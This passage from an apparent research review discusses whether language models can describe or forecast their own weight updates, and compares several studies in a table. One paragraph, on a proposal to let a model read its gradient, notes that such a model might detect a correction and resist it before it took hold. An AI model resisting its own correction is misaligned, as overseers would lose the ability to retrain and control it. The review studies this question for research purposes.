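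On new updates, a judge model accepted at least one of 100 attempted descriptions for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts. These rates are very low for 100 attempts, and a few of the accepted behaviour descriptions may have been lucky guesses. A test with swapped updates gives better evidence that the reader uses the update. The correct description was about 13% more probable per token with its own update than with another update of the same kind.

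Chen and colleagues also used the reader in reverse, to find which weights to remove from the original model to produce a desired behaviour. Removing 0.5% of the rows in the original model's weight matrices raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1% when the target was more refusals, and lowered it to 55.4% when the target was fewer. The reader therefore contains some information about what a weight change would do, even though it usually can't describe this in words.

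A developer could use such a reader to forecast by computing an update on a copy of the model and having the reader interpret it before deciding whether to apply it. But most of the forecast would then come from computing the update.

Africa has proposed letting a model read its gradient, a task between forecasting an update and describing a finished one, but the proposal is untested. His notes compare a finished weight difference to before-and-after photographs of a renovated room, whereas a gradient would show the change under way. A model that could read its gradient might detect a correction, and perhaps resist it, before it became permanent.

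He also describes a check that the model isn't guessing from context. The experimenter would take a gradient from a mistake about history and insert it while the model processed text about biology. The model would pass if it reported pressure to correct a historical date. This is a sensible control, but it tests only whether the model can read the inserted vector. A separate model trained on the same vectors might translate them equally well, and the proposal doesn't include that comparison.

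### The missing comparison

These studies differ in what they forecast and in whether an outsider attempted the same task:

| Work | What produces the answer | Target | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows project | The model, after extra training | Full fine-tuning run | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model with a passage in its prompt | One gradient step | None |
| Wang and colleagues | The model with altered activations | Full fine-tuning run | Keyword search and GPT-4o |
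| Ye and colleagues | Other models and people | Full fine-tuning run | Outsiders only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Other models | Last 80% of a run | Outsiders only |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | The model | Present behaviour | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | A retrained copy | Finished update of 64 steps | The copy is itself an outsider |
| Africa | The model, given its gradient | One virtual step | None proposed |

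No row in the table combines a model's own stated forecast, a single gradient step and an outside predictor trained on the same answers. The Fellows project probably has the closest existing design. An experimenter could replace its fine-tuning runs with single steps, which take much less compute to measure, and, as a cross-prediction control, train a second model on the same labels. It would be harder to find language models that, like the small networks, give identical outputs but update differently.
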